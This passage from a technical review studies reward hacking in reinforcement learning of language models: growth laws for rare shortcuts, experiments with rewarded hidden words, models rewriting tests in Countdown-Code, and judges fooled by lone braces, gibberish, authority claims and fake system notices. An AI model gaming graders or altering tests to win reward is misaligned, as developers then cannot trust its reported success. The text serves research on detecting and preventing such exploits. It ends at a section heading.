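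Some recipes also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference, usually the starting policy. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check grades the answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, they prove a limit on how far the penalty lets the rate of accepted wrong answers move. If training starts at the reference, follows the exact gradient and has a starting acceptance of 70%, the change is at most √(0.15/β). This limit is below 100 percentage points only if β is above 0.15, and below five points only if β is above 60. The true change may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak. The penalty also restrains genuine improvement, since it doesn't distinguish that from greater use of a shortcut.

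Finally, reinforcing the shortcut on one prompt also changes how the model responds to other prompts. Lyu and colleagues' runs of 300 steps drew on 2,229 training problems, so each problem came up about four times and received about 34 rollouts. If the shortcut appeared in a steady 0.1% of rollouts, only about 3% of the problems would ever produce it. The shortcut could not spread far in a run of that length if the policy had to discover it separately on each problem.

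A shortcut can spread because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes a lone opening brace more likely on one mathematics problem can make it more likely on the rest, since the brace doesn't depend on the problem. A wrong number that passes on only one problem lacks this advantage. Li and colleagues' toy experiment fits this account. Training reduced the wrong answers' share of rewards when each problem had its own wrong answer, but not when all the problems shared one.

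### Two growth laws

Two simple equations describe how quickly a rare shortcut might grow once all five links hold. Both treat the shortcut as one option and everything else as another, with a constant gap between their average rewards. They use expected values, as if each step sampled an unlimited number of rollouts.

In the first version, each option has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Plain policy gradient raises the shortcut's score at a speed proportional to *p*, because only a share *p* of the rollouts contain it. Raising the score by a fixed amount then raises a small probability by an amount that is also proportional to *p*. Multiplying the two gives the squared law:

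d*p*/d*t* = *kp*², so 1/*p*(*t*) = 1/*p*₀ − *kt*

Here *p*₀ is the starting rate and *k* depends on the learning rate and the reward gap. The time to reach a rate *P* is (1/*p*₀ − 1/*P*)/*k*, which is roughly proportional to 1/*p*₀ for a rare shortcut. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a version for any number of options, in which the reciprocal of an option's unnormalised weight changes at a speed that doesn't depend on that weight.

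The second version removes one factor of *p*. Natural gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores, and this correction cancels the penalty for being rare. The result is the proportional law:

d*p*/d*t* = *kp*, so *p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(*kt*)

The time to reach *P* is ln(*P*/*p*₀)/*k*, so it grows only logarithmically with 1/*p*₀. This law is a case of the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share grows at a rate set by how far its fitness exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) turns this equation into a learning algorithm, and *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for learning in games, lists as a practical benefit that the policy's own probabilities do not weight the updates. Rad and colleagues reach the same law by adding to GRPO a KL penalty on each new policy's distance from the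 previous one, which shapes each step without tying the policy to its starting point.

The two laws give very different forecasts for rare shortcuts. Suppose that under either law a shortcut takes 50 steps to rise from 1% to 5%.

| Starting rate | Steps to reach 5%, proportional law | Steps to reach 5%, squared law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 120 | 610 |
| 0.01% | 190 | 6,200 |
| 0.001% | 260 | 62,000 |

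In a 300-step run, all four shortcuts would reach 5% under the proportional law, but only the first would under the squared law. A clean screen is therefore more reassuring if the squared law holds. A shortcut at 0.075%, the highest rate consistent with no hits in 4,000 samples, would reach 5% in about 820 steps under the squared law, compared with about 130 under the proportional law.

The growth curves also differ in shape. Under the squared law, a shortcut that starts at 0.1% takes about 300 of its 610 steps to reach 0.2%, so the curve is nearly flat at first and then rises suddenly. Under the proportional law, each doubling takes about 20 steps.

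Neither law describes a real training run exactly. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes the exponent in some cases. If only the shortcut earns a reward, the standard deviation shrinks as the shortcut gets rarer, so dividing by it gives each reward more weight. In Rad and colleagues' equations, growth is then proportional to *p* to the power 1.5, and the delay to 1/√*p*₀, but this relies on large groups. In a group of 8, no advantage can exceed 2.47, so for shortcuts much rarer than one in eight, growth is again proportional to *p*².

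Chance also affects whether training amplifies a shortcut. Rad and colleagues compare the effect of small groups to genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is in a small population. When a shortcut turns up only once every few steps, one run may reward it immediately while another samples it several times without rewarding it, and this early difference affects how much the shortcut grows later.

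The assumption of separate scores is probably the most doubtful. In a real network, updates to other responses can raise or lower the shortcut's probability, and this effect doesn't have to shrink as the shortcut gets rarer, so a shortcut could grow faster than the squared law allows. But the onsets Lyu and colleagues measured were roughly proportional to one over exposure, which is closer to the squared law.

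### Competition with correct answers

Both laws compare a shortcut with all other responses, but correct answers also earn rewards, and may earn just as much. Moya and colleagues study this competition. They divide responses into correct answers, hacks (wrong answers that the grader accepts) and rejected answers. Their proofs assume a fixed grader that gives 0 or 1 and accepts every correct answer, and a policy that follows the exact gradient of its expected reward in infinitely small steps.

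Under these assumptions, the total acceptance rate never falls, but correctness can. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70%. If hacks go from 20% to 25% of accepted answers, correctness still rises, from 48% to 52.5%. If they go to 35%, correctness falls to 45.5%. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces rising reward with falling correctness if and only if, at some moment, the growing share of hacks among accepted answers lowers correctness more than higher acceptance raises it.

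They also give an exact condition for hacks to become a larger share of accepted answers. Let *s*_H, *s*_G and *s*_N be the directions in the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, and let *h* be the hacked share. The share grows if and only if:

(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *h*‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. This could happen if learning the required format helped hacks more than it helped real solutions. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with the hacked share because hacks contribute more to the update when they are more common, so hacking can reinforce itself.

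The condition implies a threshold for the share of accepted answers that are hacks, but the threshold is not the same in every setting. Moya and colleagues simulated a small policy with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. In their main setting, the threshold at the start of training works out at 25%. When hacks began at 10% of accepted answers, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

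They then fixed the starting acceptance at two thirds and the hacked share at 30%, and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Correctness rose throughout when leakage was −3, but fell after a brief rise when leakage was +1. A screen that measured only how often each type of answer occurred would have found no difference between the two policies.

In the simplest case, with one response of each type and a separate score for each, hacks increase relative to correct answers only if they are already more common. This follows from the same extra factor of *p* that produces the squared law. When two answers earn the same reward, the more common one gets more of the updates, so the ratio between them grows. Under the proportional law, that ratio would stay the same. A rare shortcut that earns no more than an honest solution may therefore become less common relative to it on prompts the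 model can already solve, even if the grader always accepts the shortcut.

Moya and colleagues checked their theory by training Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, with GRPO. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying it earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers.

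| Share of responses to test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks | 39.1% | 97.2% |

These figures are averages over five runs, and in every run acceptance rose and correctness fell. A second fine-tuning mixture gave a similar result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%. Each run used only 320 rollouts on at most 40 prompts, yet the copying spread to test tasks outside the training set. The hint looked the same in every prompt, which made it easy for the copying to carry over to new tasks.

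The grader accepted every correct answer but only about 56% of the other outputs, so correct answers also had a positive expected advantage at the start, yet they nearly disappeared. A response with a positive expected advantage therefore won't necessarily become more common when another response earns the same reward. Hacks were more common from the start, which fits the simplest case above, but copying a hint may also have been easier to learn than applying the table. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show how a rare shortcut gets started, since a group of eight already contained about three hacks on average.

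By the end of the runs, training had lost most of its ability to correct the model. If 99.4% of responses earn a reward and these are spread evenly over prompts, about 95% of groups of eight contain no failures and provide no training signal. The training record would not have revealed the problem either. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor that uses only the grader's verdicts can distinguish a run full of hacks from one in which every accepted answer is correct.

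## Does a higher starting rate mean faster amplification?

Under both growth laws, a rarer shortcut takes longer to spread if everything else is equal. Testing this requires several shortcuts that start at different rates but earn the same reward. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training, ran such a test in May 2026 with single words as the shortcuts.

Its researchers trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch of 128 responses. They combined two rewards, using a weight *w*:

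combined reward = (1 − *w*) × visible reward + *w* × hidden reward

The visible reward measured how well a response followed the instructions in the prompt. The hidden reward, which the prompt didn't mention, was 1 if the response contained a chosen word and 0 if it didn't. This shortcut is easy to study because a program can detect the word without error and the grader always accepts it.

### Six words in a forest story

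To compare starting rates, the researchers asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no other conditions. When they rewarded several words at once, the words most closely associated with forests spread fastest. They then chose six words by trial and error, ranging from common to very rare, and rewarded each in a separate run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Expected occurrences per step at the start | Steps until half of stories contain it |
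|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

The words reached the halfway mark in order of their starting rates, highest first. "Whisper" had to come first because it started above that mark, but the other five would fall in this order by chance only once in 120 times. This is reasonable evidence that shortcuts that start out more common spread sooner.

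Prime Intellect also claimed that above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves roughly three to five steps. Only "midnight" and "forgotten" can test this, since the zero for "whisper" gives no information about speed. "Forgotten" started five times as common as "midnight" and finished seven steps sooner, which is three steps per doubling. That agrees with the claim, but two points can't show whether the relationship is a straight line.

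Prime Intellect says the relationship flattens below 1% because the model spends most of the run searching for the word, but its figures don't fit this well. Between "ocean" and "midnight", the starting rate rises by a factor of 3.3 and the time falls by 26 steps, or about 15 steps per doubling. Between "Tuesday" and "copper", one doubling cuts the time by more than 55 steps. The only flat stretch is between "copper" and "ocean". By this arithmetic, which is not Prime Intellect's, differences in starting rate matter more below 1% than above it.

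The search explanation has a similar problem. At a rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps, and the chance of not seeing it in the first 20 steps is only 2%. Waiting for the first example would therefore explain only a small part of a delay of more than 100 steps, unless the true starting rate was much lower than 0.16%.

Prime Intellect did not publish the number of stories behind its starting rates. The smallest sample that could produce all six percentages is 640 stories, or five batches of 128. In a sample of that size, "Tuesday" would have appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. These counts are inferred from the rounded percentages, and a sample of 1,280 with twice as many hits would fit equally well.

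| Word | Hits in 640 stories | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.004% to 0.87% |
| Copper | 2 | 0.04% to 1.1% |
| Ocean | 3 | 0.10% to 1.4% |
| Midnight | 10 | 0.75% to 2.9% |

The first three intervals overlap almost completely. Even if "Tuesday" and "ocean" were equally common, four hits would split between them at least as unevenly as three to one in five cases out of eight. So the order of the three rarest words is uncertain, and so is the shape of the curve below 1%. We also can't tell from the table which growth law is right. If we set each law's speed so that "midnight" takes 18 steps, the proportional law predicts about 30 steps for "Tuesday" and the squared law about 185. The starting rate for "Tuesday" is uncertain enough to be consistent with both predictions.

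### Were the runs repeated?

Prime Intellect reported one run per word and no repeats with different random seeds. It put the cost of a run at $0.64, so ten runs for each of the six words would have cost less than $40.

Deng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much repeated runs can differ. They split ten runs of the same recipe into two sets of five and used the median onset of one set to predict the median of the other. Over eight recipes, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average and by 45% for the worst recipe. Their runs used a larger model on programming problems, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but single runs should vary more than medians of five. An error of 23.5% on a 45-step onset is about 11 steps, so the one-step gap between "copper" and "ocean" is meaningless. The gap between "ocean" and "midnight" is much too large to dismiss this way.

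Another problem, which repeats would not solve, is that the words differ in more than their starting rates. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up 20 points, "seven" up 12 and "river" up 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The researchers suggest that a day of the week suits a specific adventure better than an atmospheric fairy tale, so the model had to write a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit into the existing forest story. "Tuesday" may have been slow to amplify because it was rare, because it was awkward to use, or both.

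The same difficulty would affect a comparison of real shortcuts. Hard-coding an answer and rewriting a test suite usually start at different rates, but they also require different skills, and one may transfer more easily to new problems.

### Raising the rate of a single shortcut

A cleaner test keeps the shortcut the same and changes how common it is. *Countdown-Code* comes close. Its task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. It can find the right expression, or it can rewrite the test so that everything passes.

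Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned three models with about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 example responses from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They set the share of cheating examples at 5%, 10% or 20%, replacing honest examples to keep the total the same.

In all three models, hacking rose most slowly after the 5% mixture. The mixture's effect on the final level of hacking differed by model. Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80% with any of the mixtures, so the extra examples only changed how soon it got there. With the 5% mixture, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached 45% to 52% with the richer mixtures.

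This is stronger evidence than the forest stories that a shortcut grows faster when it starts out more common, because the task and the kind of cheating stayed the same. But the share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data is not the starting rate, and a model fine-tuned on 5% cheating examples may cheat in far fewer than 5% of its own responses. More cheating examples could also make the model's attempts to cheat more likely to work. The mixtures with more cheating also contained fewer honest solutions (1,600 at 20%, compared with 1,900 at 5%), which may have made honest solving a slightly weaker competitor to cheating.

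One comparison within *Countdown-Code* suggests that this competition matters a lot. Without any fine-tuning on these examples, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating in about 60% of responses after reinforcement learning. When it was first fine-tuned on a mixture with 5% cheating examples, it levelled off at about 19%. The other 95% of the examples showed the model how to solve the task honestly, so fine-tuning probably made honest answers a better source of reward, and that may have outweighed the extra practice at cheating.

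### The same word in different tasks

Prime Intellect tested the effect of competition more directly. In these runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the prompts set detailed requirements. One prompt asked for a short response about the benefits of exercise that met nine requirements, including exactly five sentences, no commas, no capital letters and at least two uses of "energy".

The researchers kept the prompts and the hidden reward fixed and changed only how the requirements counted towards the visible reward. "Silver" therefore started at the same rate in every run, so its starting rate can't explain any difference in how fast training amplified it.

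| Rule for the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Response must meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

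The slowest run took twice as long as the fastest. Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between gradients, the directions in which each reward pushes the model. Each rollout carries little information, and the visible and hidden rewards have to share it. If responses differ in visible reward and the model can still improve, most of the update goes towards the visible task, but if they all pass or all fail that task, which ones training reinforces depends on the hidden word.

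GRPO's division by the spread of rewards is one way this could happen. Suppose that one response in a group of eight contains "silver" and the hidden reward has a weight of 0.1. If all eight have the same visible score, the response with "silver" gets the maximum advantage of 2.47. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantage, because the division scales up even a tiny difference. If the visible scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated to the word, the typical advantage from "silver" drops to about 0.9. Without the division, variation in the visible scores would not weaken the average push towards "silver", so the competition would have to work in some other way.

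The results only partly fit this account. As it predicts, the three runs with a flat visible reward were the fastest. But the largest gap between neighbouring rows, 19 steps, is between the two runs with a rising visible reward. The faster of these had more room to improve, with a gain of 0.28 compared with 0.18, so competition alone should have made it the slower one. Prime Intellect suggests that the seven requirements were easier to meet, but with one run of each kind, chance is an equally good explanation.

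In another run, the researchers added a requirement to avoid the letter "v". The word "silver" spread more readily, even though it breaks this rule. Many ordinary words contain a "v", and Prime Intellect reasons that the rule capped the visible reward and left the hidden reward as the main way to improve. The rule would also be a weak deterrent because a response that already contains "every" or "have" has broken it, so adding "silver" brings no further penalty.

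Telling the model to avoid the subject backfired too. "Silver" passed the halfway mark at step 64 with no system message, at step 51 with permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, and at step 41 with an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, the instruction again gave the fastest rise, reaching half at step 53 compared with step 66 with no system message, but the run with permission did not reach half within 100 steps. Prime Intellect guesses that naming metals primes the model to produce "silver" and that small models are bad at following "do not" instructions. If so, the instruction would have raised the word's starting rate, which could be checked by taking a few thousand samples under each prompt before training.

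Sampling during training would give less warning. Once "silver" began to spread, it went from almost nothing to half of responses in roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect noted that the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the halfway mark. The variance of a yes-or-no reward with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half, so the peak almost has to come near that point, when the shortcut has already spread.

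### Is any shortcut too rare to grow?

Prime Intellect's boldest claim is that hacking has no "rarity floor". It argues that reinforcement learning will eventually amplify any shortcut with a non-zero probability, so a rare shortcut takes longer to amplify but isn't safe.

The low end of its table shows that a minimum exposure measured in one training set-up can be far too high to rule out amplification in another. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no shortcut took off at an exposure below about 1.9 rewarded rollouts per step. But "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" started at 0.2 to 0.6, and all took off. Even at the top of their confidence intervals, their exposures would be below 1.8.

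But this falls well short of showing that training will amplify a shortcut however rare it is. The rarest word in the experiment appeared in about one story in 600, and the evidence comes from one company's blog post about a 1-billion-parameter model. A 100-step run produces 12,800 stories, so a word with a starting rate of one in a million would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing even once. In nearly all such runs, training would have no example of the word to reinforce. The conditions were also unusually favourable to amplification. The grader accepted the word every time, a single word can fit into almost any response, and the forest prompt had no requirements that competed with it. Prime Intellect lists weak competition from the visible reward as one of three conditions for hacking, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that rarity only affects speed.

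Results are mixed for larger models on a less artificial shortcut. *Countdown-Code* put eight off-the-shelf models through reinforcement learning without first showing them any cheating, with more than 100,000 rollouts each. All eight give some tiny probability to rewriting the test, but only two learned to exploit the task. The other six improved at the arithmetic instead. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating. A longer run might have changed the result, but developers need to know what will happen in the run they have planned.

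Training can also make a rare behaviour rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that choose between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is the right choice after an occasional rule change. The models learned from their training text how often to switch. When changes were common enough, reinforcement learning improved their choices. When changes were very rare, the models kept earning rewards with the key, and training cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The hammer is a correct answer rather than a shortcut, but the update works the same way for both. Some of the starting models improved with one group size but not with another, even with the same total number of attempts.

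"Tuesday" had no equivalent of the key, because no other word earned the hidden reward. This may be the main reason the two experiments gave opposite results. It also helps explain why Deng and colleagues found a policy that had a higher starting rate but took longer to reach onset.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines both influences in one equation. Its researchers measured how common various behaviours were after supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning could change those rates dramatically. They predicted the changes more accurately when they also took into account how well the reward function paid each behaviour relative to the alternatives. If π is the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, and *g* is the number of within-group standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the alternatives, the log-odds *L* of the behaviour change at the rate:

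d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κη* *g* π(1 − π)

The constant *κη* sets the overall speed of learning. For a rare behaviour, the equation reduces to the squared law, so halving the starting rate roughly doubles the wait. But the sign of *g* determines whether the behaviour grows or shrinks, and the starting rate does not affect this because π(1 − π) is never negative. The researchers used only measurements from before training and the same value of *κη* to predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

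## Which of several shortcuts will training exploit first?

A grader can have several flaws, and a developer who can't fix them all before training needs to know which one the policy will exploit first. Testing the grader alone is not enough to predict this. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave junk answers, such as lone symbols and random text, to two small judges. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model, and the other was R1-Distill-Verifier, a copy they had fine-tuned to grade mathematics more accurately. The general model accepted 23.6% of the symbol-only answers and the fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5%, so neither looked safe. But during reinforcement learning, the policy learned to fool only the fine-tuned judge. After about 450 iterations, it began answering with a single opening brace or long stretches of gibberish.

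Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the general model's weaknesses, but one way to do so is to write a brace, which takes no skill. Lyu and colleagues start from the simpler idea that training can reinforce only what the policy samples and the judge rewards. The first shortcut to spread should therefore be the one with the highest exposure, and neither propensity nor acceptance rate alone should predict it as well.

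### Planting fourteen shortcuts

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A language-model judge supplied the only reward, while a separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. Thirteen of their 14 families of junk answers came from Huang and colleagues. The other, openers such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them, came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which found that language-model judges often reward such phrases and lone punctuation marks.

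They chose one string from each family (for gibberish, fresh random characters each time) and submitted it to every judge as the answer to 471 problems. The exact string matters, because its acceptance rate could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points. This partly explains the puzzle about the two judges. Both judges accepted symbols in general about equally often, but the fine-tuned judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems and the general model on only 13%.

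The unmodified policy produced junk in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been about 70 times lower than that of any shortcut that training later amplified, so training at those rates would have left nothing to predict. Natural rates can also be misleading, because a judge may accept the same formats that the policy favours. If propensity and acceptance rise together, an experiment can't separate their effects.

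Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the policy by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the chosen strings. Each family made up 6, 24 or 80 of the examples (0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%). They divided the families at random into three groups and rotated these doses between three versions of the starting policy.

| Starting policy | Group A (5 families) | Group B (5 families) | Group C (4 families) |
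|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Seed 1 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Seed 2 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

This arrangement is a Latin square, in which every dose appears once in each row and column. A string that a judge often accepts is therefore rare in one starting policy and common in another, while its acceptance rate stays the same.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four of these covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies and two pools of problems. The hard pool contained problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy pool contained those solved five to seven times. Nine more runs tested three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs used a policy fine-tuned without planted strings.

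### One run in detail

A shortcut's exposure in these runs is 256 times the product of its propensity and its acceptance rate. The two strings that R1-Distill-Verifier accepted most readily show how the planted doses change the ranking. The exposures below are reconstructed using those doses in place of the measured propensities.

| Starting policy | "{" (accepted on 63% of problems) | "Thought process:" (accepted on 61%) |
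|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 4.0% dose, exposure 6.5 | 1.2% dose, exposure 1.9 |
| Seed 1 | 0.3% dose, exposure 0.5 | 4.0% dose, exposure 6.2 |
| Seed 2 | 1.2% dose, exposure 1.9 | 0.3% dose, exposure 0.5 |

In the run with seed 1, the first shortcut to take off, which the doses and acceptance rates suggest was "Thought process:", had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. The judge accepted the brace slightly more often, but the policy wrote it so rarely that the brace would have earned only about one reward every two steps, compared with about six per step for "Thought process:".

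Another string with a 4.0% dose was more common after fine-tuning than the winner, "Thought process:". Equal doses don't produce exactly equal propensities, because the model learns some strings better than others. But that string's higher propensity did not make up for its lower acceptance rate. A string 10% more common than "Thought process:", for example, would have had lower exposure if the judge accepted it on less than 55% of problems.

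### Twelve runs with a winner

Training exploited at least one shortcut in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure of the 14 shortcuts.

| Score | Runs in which it ranked the winner first | AUC in the 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

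Exposure's lead over acceptance rate in AUC looks small because most of the comparisons behind it are easy. Only 9 of the 336 combinations of run and shortcut were exploited, and many of the others involved strings that the judge almost never accepted. Acceptance rate can rule those out without any information about the policy. It is much worse for ranking strings that the judge often accepts, which a developer has to do when deciding what to repair first.

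In 5 of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest propensity nor the highest acceptance rate, as in the run with seed 1. This is good evidence that both factors matter, but it doesn't show that they matter equally. Lyu and colleagues found that a score combining the two would still rank every winner first if it weighted the logarithm of propensity anywhere from 0.46 to 1.66 times as heavily as the logarithm of acceptance rate.

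A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether training would exploit it. The AUC was 0.379, where 0.5 is chance, so the less accurate judges were not the ones that training exploited most. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the general model it came from, yet training exploited it with all three starting policies on hard problems. Training exploited the general model only with seed 1, where the dose of "Thought process:" was highest. The policy was the same for both judges, so its strength can't explain the difference. This makes Huang and colleagues' explanation less likely, although they trained a larger policy without planting anything.

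The 12 runs provide less evidence than 12 independent experiments would, because they started from only three policies. If one of those policies was unusually prone to repeating a certain string, that would affect every run that started from it. Lyu and colleagues therefore also counted results by starting policy. For all nine policies, including the six new ones described below, exposure gave the correct prediction in every exploited run. Acceptance rate alone did so for two policies, and propensity alone for four.

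The effect of dose was less certain. In the runs with the first four judges, training exploited none of the 112 combinations of run and shortcut at the 0.3% dose, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. This increase was in the expected direction but narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The test had little power because all nine cases involved the same four families. Even the most extreme result the design allowed would have given a *p* of 0.017.

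### Making the two factors disagree

In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than a developer would normally expect. Lyu and colleagues therefore built six more starting policies, each with only two planted shortcuts that together took up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one shortcut had the higher propensity and the other had the higher acceptance rate. They recorded their predictions before training.

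| Pair (winner first) | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Predicted onset | Onset of each shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claim / unsupported explanation | 2.13% / 0.59% | 61% / 90% | 3.33 / 1.35 | 82 | 60 / none |
| The same pair, second seed | 2.16% / 0.39% | 61% / 90% | 3.37 / 0.89 | 81 | 50 / 70 |
| "{" / "Thought process:" | 2.46% / 0.66% | 69% / 86% | 4.33 / 1.46 | 62 | 40 / 50 |
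| The same pair, second seed | 2.58% / 0.56% | 69% / 86% | 4.55 / 1.24 | 59 | 40 / 170 |
| Unsupported explanation / fake system notice | 1.40% / 1.87% | 90% / 30% | 3.23 / 1.43 | 84 | 60 / none |
| The same pair, second seed | 1.59% / 2.02% | 90% / 30% | 3.66 / 1.55 | 74 | 50 / none |

An authority claim is a sentence such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." An unsupported explanation asserts that the answer follows from some theorems without doing any mathematics. The judge accepted the explanation more often, but the policy wrote the authority claim four to six times as often, and training exploited the authority claim first. In the last two rows, training exploited the explanation before a more common string because the judge accepted the explanation three times as often.

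Exposure correctly predicted which shortcut training would exploit first in all six runs. Predictions from acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in the first four runs, and predictions from propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two. Each run used a different policy, so these results are more independent than those of the main runs.

The test included no close contests. In each pair, the winner's exposure was more than twice the other's, and Lyu and colleagues had decided in advance not to train any policy in which the leading shortcut's exposure was less than 1.3 times the other's. They also tried to pair the unsupported explanation with "Thought process:" under a judge that accepted the first twice as often as the second. They dropped that pair because, when they resampled their measurements, exposure and propensity favoured different shortcuts in only 55% to 66% of the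 repeats. A screen of a few thousand samples may therefore be too small to predict which of two closely matched shortcuts will win, even if exposure is the right thing to measure.

### Does repairing the favourite help?

If exposure determines which shortcut training exploits first, removing the shortcut with the highest exposure should lead training to exploit the one with the next highest, and removing a shortcut with low exposure should change nothing. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one shortcut regardless of the judge's decision. They chose runs in which exposure and acceptance rate led to different predictions, and again recorded the predictions beforehand.

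In two runs, blocking the shortcut that the judge accepted most often did not change the winner. In the third, blocking the original winner led to a win for the shortcut with the second-highest exposure. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate alone predicted it in none.

The prediction failed in the fourth run, in which the original winner was blocked and the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the most vulnerable of the first four judges. Exposure predicted that the fake system notice described earlier would win, but the authority claim did. The judge accepted the notice only slightly more often than the starting policy's outputs overall (30% against 26%), so the notice's rejections nearly cancelled out its rewards. Exposure doesn't reflect this because it counts only the rewards.

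Correcting for rejections would have moved the notice out of first place, but the prediction would still have been wrong, because the unsupported explanation would have ranked above the authority claim. Their exposures were 2.15 and 2.04, and the two-shortcut runs had not included a pair this close.

In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the shortcut that had originally won, another took off only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Repairing the worst of several flaws in a grader may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. The ranking is more useful for choosing which flaw to repair next, if it is redone after each repair.

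### Why the first winner can lose its place

In three of the six runs with two planted shortcuts, the second shortcut had replaced the initial winner by step 300. Its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, so the exposure ranking did not predict the change.

The group average explains this. Early in training, the judge accepts about 21% of outputs, so both shortcuts in a pair such as the authority claim (accepted 61% of the time) and the explanation (90%) do much better than average. The one that collects rewards faster spreads first. Once most outputs in a group contain authority claims, the average rises towards 61%, and another authority claim gains almost nothing. The explanation, at 90%, is still well above the average and can now start to replace the authority claim.

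This works only if the policy still produces the other shortcut by then. In one run with this pair, explanations disappeared from the outputs before the average rose, and the authority claim remained the leading shortcut. In the other run, some explanations survived, and they took off 20 steps after the authority claim. The outcomes in the table fit this account. The second shortcut took over in three of the four runs where the judge accepted it more often than the winner, and in neither of the two where the judge accepted it less often. The same was true of the two main runs and one blocked run in which a second shortcut took off.

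A shortcut that is rare but nearly always accepted may lag behind others early in training and still overtake them later. A developer who cares about the model's final state should therefore look at acceptance rates as well as exposures.

### High exposure without exploitation

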